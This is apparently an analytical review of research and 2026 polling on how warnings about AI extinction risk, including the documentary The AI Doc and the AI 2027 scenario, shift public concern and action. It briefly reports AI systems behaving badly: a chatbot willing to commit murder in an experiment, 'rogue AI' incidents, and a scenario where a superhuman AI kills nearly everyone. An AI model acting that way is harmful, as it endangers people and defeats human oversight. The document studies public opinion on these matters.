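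*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reported that videos raised awareness more than articles did, by an average of 4.8%. This is the earliest evidence on format in AI warnings, but the videos and articles also differed in content. The videos included clips of the physicist Stephen Hawking on CNN and CNBC, a compilation titled "LAST WARNING" featuring Elon Musk, and "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E" by the YouTube entertainer PewDiePie. The articles came from Vox, Salon and *The Washington Post*. Hawking's fame may have mattered more than the video format. The sample came from Prolific, an online panel of paid participants, and a reader of the paper warned that the panel is more liberal and educated than the public.

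The group behind that study, the Existential Risk Observatory, campaigns to make the public aware of such risks. In April 2023 it ran a follow-up with 350 Americans and seven news items, adding a question about concern, rated from 0 to 10. Concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

Two articles in *Time* each raised readers' concern by 1.3 points but had different effects on their average estimate of the chance of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article, which called for shutting down advanced AI, raised that estimate by 11 percentage points, while an article by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. Only 50 participants read each article, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

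The two Fox News items raised concern least, by 0.7 and 0.9 points, and fewer people trusted their source. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that reputable outlets persuade better, but the items' content may also explain the difference. One of the Fox items was a video about the White House responding to concerns over AI, which sounds less alarming than a professor calling for experiments to stop.

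*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

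Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
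| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't catching up with the others. They may have changed their estimates because the arguments were new to them, or because they were more willing to defer to the speaker. The fall among experts came from only two people. The averages are approximate because attendees chose from ranges such as 40–60%, so moving up one range could count as a 20-point increase.

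This audience was unusually worried before the talk, with an average answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. About 180 people attended, and 40 completed only the first survey. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4, and it would be lower still if some became less worried.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the changes are 3,734 times more probable under the best-fitting rate of upward movement than if people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down. That rules out chance as the main cause, but social pressure could also have raised answers after an hour in a room with a persuasive speaker. Soares also had a stake in the result, as the speaker, a co-author of both the book and the study, and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns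 about superhuman AI. The anonymous survey and Kestin's counterarguments reduce these problems, but a comparison group at an unrelated book talk would have reduced them more.

### Extinction last, jobs first

The studies so far generally found that warnings of catastrophe made people see AI as more dangerous. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that extinction was the weakest theme and jobs the strongest, and it is the main evidence against using such warnings to mobilise people. Its method explains how this finding and the earlier ones can both be true.

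In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Using maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), they showed each of the 1,063 participants 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which was the least. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times in all, which makes the ranking fairly precise for a survey of this size.

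MaxDiff has a real advantage over ordinary ratings. People asked to rate messages one at a time often give high marks to all of them, whereas MaxDiff forces them to choose. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

In the invented example below, 100 people each see the same four messages once. The last two columns show two possibilities for how much each message raises concern on a 100-point scale.

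| Message | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score | Effect on concern, case A | Effect on concern, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 | 10 | +0.40 | +12 | +7 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 | +9 | +4 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 | +6 | +1 |
| Extinction | 5 | 50 | −0.45 | +2 | −3 |

In case A, every message raises concern. In case B, each effect is five points lower, and the extinction message lowers concern. The gaps between messages are the same, so people who choose the message that moves them most would make the same choices in both cases. MaxDiff therefore can't distinguish a weak message from a harmful one. A negative score doesn't show that a message lowers concern, because the scores always add up to zero and some message has to fall below it. Researchers would need a group that saw no message to find out whether the extinction message lowers concern.

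The ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because headlines about extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous while appealing to them less than messages about jobs. The two methods complement each other, since MaxDiff makes people choose between messages and separate ratings do not. The MaxDiff ranking suggests that when people have to choose where to direct their effort, they usually choose jobs over extinction.

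The survey asked what would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, so it measured their intentions rather than what they did. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore score highest in the survey and still lead few people to contact their representative.

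Three messages are also a small sample of the possible ways to warn people about extinction. One message can lower the results for a whole theme, as happened with mental health because of a one-sentence story about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt reality. Emotionally vivid storytelling generally did less well than plain statements of risk. This is slight evidence against entertainment formats, though a single sentence has little room for what makes a story absorbing.

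*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends campaigning on jobs and children first, then using the public pressure to win rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, anger about chatbots and teenage suicide might lead to compulsory safety testing and independent audits. The researchers admit that the pressure might instead produce only parental controls. In that case, the best-scoring messages would have done little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

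### Terror management theory and the fear of extinction messages

One of the researchers' three explanations for why people don't respond to warnings of extinction is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, and people who expect much less will find a fast-moving scenario such as AI 2027 unrealistic. Another is that people engage more with information about themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This agrees with the finding that fear appeals work better when they stress personal risk as well as severity.

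The remaining explanation is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off these defences, so most people dismiss it. The researchers acknowledge that they are inferring this from other topics and have no direct evidence on AI.

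*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual way to test the theory. Some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After an unrelated task, everyone rates essays for and against their country. According to the theory, those who wrote about death should prefer the patriotic essay more strongly.

For years this seemed to be one of the best-supported findings in social psychology, but large replications have often failed to find it. The best-known attempt, *Many Labs 4* by Klein, Cook and colleagues, repeated a classic 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 people. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17. They wanted to learn whether help from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed, but they couldn't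 tell because the effect didn't appear with or without that help, according to FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*.

Researchers can reasonably analyse data like these in many ways, for instance by excluding different participants. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most of its analyses gave evidence against the effect. Outside Many Labs 4, Treger and colleagues report several more failed replications, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes another two, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

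The older literature looks more favourable before correction for unpublished failures. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on a related claim, that people reminded of death follow whichever social norm is prominent at the time. The average effect was 0.34, but the corrected estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) assesses between 643 and 825 studies of terror management theory's central claim and calls the replication evidence conflicting. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic's commentary on that review, suggests that the review may put an end to the theory.

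*Registered Replication Report*, a study of 3,447 participants across 22 laboratories, confirmed the theory's claim that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. The effect was strongest when there was no delay. But the argument about AI also depends on those thoughts making people reject the message, and that kind of defensive reaction has proved hard to reproduce.

The survey's ranking doesn't fit the explanation well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about inequality, which don't. Children were one of the two strongest themes, even though people discussing children and AI in focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves. In Roniger's experiment, the most frightening article about extinction raised perceived risk instead of provoking a general rejection. Tannenbaum and colleagues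 also found that fear appeals mentioning death didn't show the pattern the theory predicts.

The extinction messages still came last, but people might find them remote, implausible or hopeless even without a special defence against thoughts of death. If reminders of death were the problem, a film-maker would do best to avoid them, but if remoteness is the problem, a film could show the catastrophe reaching an ordinary family.

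### Stories against plain text

A few experiments come closer to comparing entertaining warnings with sober ones. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read a short text about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version described a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. The texts were first drafted with ChatGPT in 2023.

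Every text raised concern, and those about a single victim raised it very slightly more (by 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about the same size). Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference (0.04 points), while a sense of control over the risk accounted for almost none. But readers rated vividness themselves, so those who were already more worried may have found the same story more vivid.

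Most of the texts were about existing harms. One reader of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the advice applies to extinction, because takeover scenarios seem to backfire when they become too specific. But the study has some evidence against this, since its most compelling text was about an invented victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. Extinction has no real victims, so fiction may be the only way to describe one.

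Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* compared a story about gradually losing control of AI with three explanatory texts. One described experts' concerns, another explained how an AI might pursue a goal too literally, and the third used an analogy with an eight-year-old to explain superintelligence. Readers then rated how the text had changed their concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). The story averaged 1.88, and the explanatory texts averaged 1.24 to 1.52.

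With 25 readers for each text, the differences between the four were not statistically significant. The story scored about half a point higher than the other three combined, with a margin of error of about half a point, which doesn't account for singling out the highest of four scores. The story also took longer to read and made a different argument. The scale had three answers for becoming more concerned and only one for becoming less concerned, which made a positive result more likely. A fifth of the readers were Wilson's friends and family.

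People who know the subject well may react differently to a dramatic scenario. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings: a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a sober excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. No reading changed opinions significantly more than the others.

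Russell's excerpt received the most favourable ratings. When asked what was implausible in the reading, one expert complained of "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". This is an example of message discounting, but it is one person's comment. Only 87 experts reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. About a tenth of the experts Field contacted took part, and those who did may have had unusually firm opinions.

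No published trial appears to have compared an entertaining presentation of AI risk, such as a comedy, dramatised scene or film, with a sober account of the same content. The direct evidence therefore can't show whether entertainment framing raises concern, lowers it or makes little difference.

Researchers could have a scriptwriter and a journalist present the same claims and recommended action at the same length, and show a third group something unrelated. If the entertaining version had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations, as Oschatz and Marker found for stories in general, the trial would need about 800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers could also repeat the questions a month later and count how many people in each group actually wrote to a representative.

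## Polls and behaviour as AI warnings became popular entertainment

Without a trial comparing entertaining AI warnings with sober ones, the nearest substitute is to track public opinion as entertaining warnings spread. In 2025 and 2026, warnings of AI catastrophe reached cinemas, Netflix and YouTube, while pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI and extinction. Concern rose on some measures and hardly changed on others, and real events gave people many other reasons to worry.

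### A documentary, a scenario and YouTube channels

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Its distributor, Focus Features, promoted it as the work of the film-makers behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and *Navalny*. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks researchers, critics and the heads of AI companies what kind of world his child will inherit. The film tells a story with a sympathetic main character, but viewers can't dismiss it as fiction.

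Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. According to The Numbers, the film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026, took $646,020 in its first weekend and earned about $1.27 million in total. At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 people, or 0.04% of American adults. The average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the opening weekend. Even if every viewer had gone from unconcerned to concerned, no national poll could have detected the change.

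The film became available on the streaming service Peacock and then, on 15 September, on Netflix in the United States, as Moore (2026) had announced in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release*. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) says "hundreds of millions" of people can now conveniently watch it, though far fewer may have done so.

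AI 2027, a scenario told through dated events, came out in April 2025. Some critics call it a thriller or fan fiction. Its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In one of its two endings, companies and governments keep racing to build more powerful AI, and a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and people survive. The careers charity 80,000 Hours turned the scenario into a half-hour YouTube video that has millions of views.

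AI warnings seem to have found their largest measured audiences on YouTube. Drew Spartz's video about a chatbot's willingness to commit murder had about 100 times as many views as *The AI Doc* had cinemagoers. But a view may last only a few seconds, and one person can account for several, whereas cinemagoers usually stay to the end. The audience for comedy about AI is even harder to measure, because comedians usually spend only a few minutes of a longer set on it.

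### The film-makers' aims and their critics

Tristan Harris, who appears in *The AI Doc* and co-founded the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology, hopes that fear will change how companies and countries behave. In the Democracy Now! interview *The AI Doc* (2026), he compares AI development to an arms race and says it will change once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. In the same interview, Roher says, "I'm really scared", and describes struggling to keep what he knows separate from everyday life.

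Harris's theory depends on viewers drawing that conclusion from their fear. Some may instead react as Reagan did to *The Day After*, and want their own country to stay strong.

The campaign around the film tries to direct that reaction. The Center for Humane Technology wants to create "massive public pressure", and asks viewers to share the film with five people and host screenings. Its web page for people who have just watched the film, *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide, a policy report and an invitation to join a campaign called the Human Movement. These give viewers a recommended response, which *The Terminator* does not. Most of the campaign's seven principles concern more everyday matters than extinction, such as product testing, legal liability, meaningful work and personal data, although one calls for international limits on AI.

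Decca Muldowney and the linguist Emily Bender think the film misleads its audience. Bender agreed to be interviewed for it because she expected it to make sense of the public argument over AI. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call the film "hype of the doomer-booster variety". They mean that people who predict catastrophe and people who predict paradise both overestimate what the technology can do.

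Muldowney and Bender object partly to the film's structure. Roher first talks to people who expect disaster, then to people who expect wonders, and then seems to look for a way between them. The pair noticed that many clips in this third part come from interviews used earlier, so the editing creates the film's apparent movement from fear to hope to balance. Roher also leaves large claims unchallenged, such as one speaker's idea that AI can uncover the patterns of the whole universe. Muldowney and Bender prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, another documentary from the same festival, which covers AI's history, its environmental damage and the working conditions behind it.

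Bender is a long-standing critic of claims about AI's power and disliked how the film turned out, so she is not a neutral reviewer. But researchers could test the criticism. If Muldowney and Bender are right, viewers will leave the film thinking AI is more capable, as well as fearing it more. Researchers who asked only about fear would count the film as a success and miss the change in how capable viewers think AI is.

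### YouGov's series on the end of the human race

The longest run of comparable polls comes from YouGov, which questions members of an online panel. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how worried they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. An earlier question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people, so YouGov changed the order of the questions, added eight other possible causes of extinction and asked another 1,000 people. The result was again 46%.

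YouGov repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023), and MarketingProfs reports the late 2024 result. YouGov (2025) gives figures for March and June 2025. YouGov also surveyed people just after *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas (YouGov, 2026).

| Date | People | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
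| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points after 2023, but by April 2026 it had returned to about its level of three years earlier. Most of the recovery came before *The AI Doc* was first shown publicly, and the two-point rise between June 2025 and April 2026 is well within the margin of error.

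AI 2027 came out between the March and June polls of 2025, when concern rose from 37% to 43%. This is weak evidence that the scenario had an effect, because six points is barely more than chance could produce with samples of this size, and other worries rose too. The shares of people who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and loss of face-to-face contact each went up by five points, although AI 2027 does not warn about these. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society had also risen from 34% to 40% before the scenario appeared. Americans seem to have become more negative about AI in general.

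They were also less worried about extinction than about any of the 15 other harms on the list. In April 2026, 18% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63% for deepfakes, 45% for job replacement and 37% for the reinforcement of social biases, which was the next lowest. This agrees with the survey in which messages about extinction came last.

### A gap between liberals and conservatives

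By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had begun to differ by ideology. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, this increase alone would raise the national figure by nearly five percentage points.

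YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap on a broader question that month, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

The gap seems to have been smaller earlier in the year. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Travis M., reporting a study for the website Clearer Thinking, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. The questions differ, so these results don't show exactly when the change happened. The comparison of liberals and conservatives uses only data from 2023 and September 2026.

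The gap between liberals and conservatives may have widened because of who gave the warnings. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. If liberals were already more inclined to believe such warnings, a month of them would widen the gap. Republicans may also feel less alarmed while a Republican administration runs AI policy.

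Entertainment could also have contributed to this pattern if liberals are more likely to watch or believe documentaries about technology. But conservatives' concern did not fall, so there is no sign here of a backfire like the one that may have happened among Republicans who watched *Don't Look Up*.

### Why the headline figures differ so much

Several polls in September 2026 produced more dramatic headlines. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) gives a similar account of a Politico poll, probably the same one. In CBS News'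 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but they wanted to slow its development rather than stop it.

Earlier that summer, 27% of voters had told pollsters for The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) that human extinction because of AI was likely. The figures are easier to reconcile when they stand beside what people were asked to judge:

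| Poll | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity will probably go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, April | Concern that AI "will cause" the end of the human race | 45% |
| The Express Tribune, September | A moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival | 73% |

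More people accept weaker claims about AI risk than stronger ones. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but wouldn't call extinction likely.

The answer options also affect the results. In YouGov's April poll, 45% were concerned and 18% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the concerned share to 54% (45 / 83 = 0.54). Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. The "not sure" option could therefore account for roughly nine of the 28 points between the two polls. The rest could come from wording, the way the polls were conducted or a real change since April, so the two figures can't be read as a rise in concern from 45% to 73%.

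People who worry about survival may not have a robot takeover in mind either. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives. That was little changed from Quinnipiac's March poll, even though the film's cinema run, its arrival on Netflix and a series of alarming news stories had come in between.

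Even a well-worded question can create some of the concern it measures. In April 2023, YouGov first asked people about the end of the human race from any cause, without mentioning AI, and 43% were concerned. It then asked about AI causing it, and 46% were concerned. Concern about one cause should not exceed concern about all causes, so naming AI probably made the danger easier to imagine. A vivid film may have a similar effect.

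Majorities can also agree with claims that are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) describes an October 2025 poll in which 61% thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence. In YouGov's poll the following April, 54% said AI was already more intelligent than people or likely to become so. Some people may have changed their minds between the polls, but many probably have no settled view and tend to accept whatever possibility a question presents.

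### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory avoids this problem by asking people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts them as aware of the risk if the list includes AI, robots or computers. The series in Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* uses samples of 300 Americans from the online panel Prolific:

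| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

In April 2023, 12% of people named AI unprompted on this measure, while 46% told YouGov they were concerned when asked about AI directly. Three years later, YouGov's figure was almost the same, but the unprompted figure had nearly tripled by August. The main change may therefore be that more people now think of AI when they think about extinction. This is closer to a change in attention than in worry, and popular media should have the most effect on attention.

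Awareness has almost certainly risen among these panel members, since the increase from 24% to 34% exceeds its margin of error of about 7 points. It is unclear whether the rise has also sped up, as the Observatory more tentatively suggests. Awareness grew by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and by 1.25 points a month afterwards. But with 300 people in each survey, the difference between those rates, about 0.8 points a month, is smaller than its margin of error of about 1.1 points.

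The list has only three places, so AI can enter it because another danger has dropped off. The Covid-19 pandemic was still a fresh memory in December 2022, for example, and may have held a place that AI later took. Prolific's members also answer online questionnaires, many of them now about AI, so they may have started thinking of it sooner than other Americans. The Observatory calls the method rough, says some participants don't take the questions seriously, and doesn't consider 34% very meaningful as an absolute figure.

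### Belief without priority

People who believe that AI may end humanity can still care more about other issues. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues that mattered most to them. Overall, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

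People who expected AI to end humanity were apparently only a little more likely than everyone else to treat it as a political priority. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI highly, only about 2% both held the belief and ranked AI highly. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction (2/27). The other 4% who named AI as a top issue came from the 73% who did not call extinction likely, and made up between 5% and 6% of that group (4/73). Both percentages are approximate because the original figures are rounded. Most voters who prioritised AI presumably had another concern in mind, such as jobs.

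Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. Jain compares the issue to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022. On this view, AI could become a major issue very quickly. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that this would take a crisis.

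The comparison is imperfect because abortion was already a familiar issue with large organisations on both sides, and the court's decision gave voters an obvious target. After an AI accident, people might disagree about who was responsible and what to do.

Another explanation is that many people who say extinction is likely don't believe it the way they believe a bill is due on Friday. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 18% of Americans said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade. If they had all meant this literally, many more of them would probably have changed their plans for work, savings and children. A film may therefore persuade someone to answer "likely" in a poll without changing much else about what they think or do.

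The Argument's poll took place before most of the summer's incidents and before September's warnings, so it can't show whether the issue's salience later rose to match voters' concern. Asking the same voters the same question again would show whether the 6% had grown.

### From opinion to action

Large majorities of Americans support regulating AI. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 75% wanted more regulation, including 48% who wanted much more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

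Public support for regulating AI doesn't seem to depend much on fear of catastrophe. Engagious found that people backed six policies, including a "kill switch" for emergencies and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In Roniger's experiment, a hopeful article raised support for a regulator at least as much as a frightening one. If most people already want regulation, a film that makes them more afraid can add little to that support. It could still make them more willing to give time or money to the issue, or to vote based on it.

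Opinion polls are poor evidence of that willingness. None of the results above show whether people donated, joined a protest or contacted a representative. The Center for Humane Technology could in principle count how many viewers downloaded its discussion guide or joined the Human Movement, and a count by date and source would be better evidence than another question about concern. But joining a mailing list takes only a minute, so it would be more useful to know how many members did something else a month later.

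Voting is even harder to interpret, because voters also judge candidates on taxes, immigration and other issues. If AI is a top-two issue for 6% of voters, it can rarely decide an election unless the race is very close. A voter who supports strict AI laws may also find that both candidates support them, or that neither has mentioned them.

A campaign could be sizeable even though few voters consider AI a priority. The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters, so the 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI highly would be over 3 million people. If one in a hundred of them wrote to a representative, they would send more than 30,000 letters, an average of about 70 for each member of the House of Representatives. The figures are rough and the one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, but they show why a campaign might gain more from persuading existing believers to act than from creating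 new ones.

### Other causes of the rise

Much of the recent rise in worry came while AI was in the news for alarming reasons. The Existential Risk Observatory attributes increased awareness to faster progress in AI and to a "rogue AI summer" of heavily covered incidents. Democracy Now! notes that AI-driven hacks and other incidents had alarmed people since *The AI Doc* came out. Quinnipiac introduces its poll as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and The Express Tribune mentions warnings from industry figures.

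The order of events rules out some explanations:

| Date in 2026 | Event or survey |
|---|---|
| 27 March | *The AI Doc* opens in cinemas |
| 31 March–2 April | YouGov finds 45% concerned |
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument finds 27% expecting extinction and 6% prioritising AI |
| Summer | A series of incidents involving AI |
| August | 34% name AI without a prompt |
| 15 September | *The AI Doc* arrives on Netflix |
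| 16–18 September | News outlets report the Politico and CBS polls, amid warnings from the industry |
| 30 September | Quinnipiac reports 73% concerned |

Netflix viewing can't have caused the rise to 34%, because the film wasn't on Netflix yet. It also can't have had much effect on a poll that newspapers reported on 16 September, because pollsters must have done the interviews before many people had time to watch. The cinema audience was too small to explain any of the figures. The film could have influenced people indirectly through reviews, interviews and shared clips, as publicity for ABC's *The Day After* seems to have done, but it received far less coverage.

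Worry also rose in Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduces its findings with a reference to a series of warnings about AI that week. The Netflix date that Moore reported was for the American service, so that release probably wasn't what worried the British, although they could watch the same YouTube videos as Americans.

Insiders' warnings may not explain everything either. In April 2023, YouGov randomly varied how it asked about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% among people given no arguments and 61% among those told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks". With only a few hundred people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. However, one sentence in a questionnaire is a much weaker influence than weeks of news, and the warnings of 2026 came after people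 had seen AI do far more.

Experience with AI is another possible cause, though it probably doesn't raise concern much by itself. In the same 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But YouGov's national figure was no higher in April 2026, when 37% of Americans used AI at least weekly. Early users may have been more concerned because they were younger, as 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those over 65.

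Entertainment and real events are not fully separate causes of public concern. Spartz's most popular video was about a real experiment. An incident gives video-makers a subject and viewers a reason to click, and the video then brings the incident to people who missed the news report. If concern then rises, either one alone might not have had the same effect. Public worry can also encourage entertainment about AI, because a streaming service has more reason to promote a film on the subject when people are already talking about it.

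### Data that could separate the causes

The simplest improvement would be to survey the same people repeatedly, asking each time what they had watched. If concern rose from 50% to 62% among viewers and from 44% to 52% among non-viewers (invented figures), the viewers' extra gain would be 12 − 8 = 4 points. The subtraction removes the effect of news that reached both groups equally, but viewers probably follow AI news more closely, and the effect of that difference would remain.

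One existing survey is partly suitable. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports responses from 1,330 adults in February and March, before *The AI Doc* opened, and 1,320 in June and July. The panel was recruited by random sampling, so it is a better guide to the public than volunteers on a website. But if 0.04% of adults saw the film in cinemas, a sample of that size would include about 0.5 viewers on average. Even if 5% of adults later watched it on Netflix, the sample would include only about 66 of them, too few to detect a small effect, so researchers would need to recruit extra viewers.

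If concern about AI rose faster after 15 September in countries where people could stream the film than in similar countries where they could not, the film would be a more likely cause. Australia may be one of the countries where they could not. A reader there complained under the Center for Humane Technology's announcement that the film was not on Amazon Prime and that the YouTube link did not work, though Australians could still read most of the same news about AI. The study of carbon offsets near cinemas showing *An Inconvenient Truth* used the same logic within one country.

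Researchers could also create a difference in viewing themselves by offering a randomly chosen half of 10,000 people a small payment to watch *The AI Doc*. They would then compare everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. Suppose 45% of the first group watched the film, compared with 5% of the second, and concern ended up 4 points higher in the first group. The offer would have led an extra 40% of the first group to watch, so the average effect on those viewers would be about 4 / 0.40 = 10 points. News would affect both groups alike. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the 4-point difference would be about 2 points.

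This design would estimate the effect on people who watch the film because they are paid, who may differ from those who choose to watch it anyway. Offering a third group the same payment to read a sober report would also test whether the format matters. If participants let researchers link their answers to petition signatures or donations, the study could test whether watching leads people to act, which none of the 2026 polls measured.
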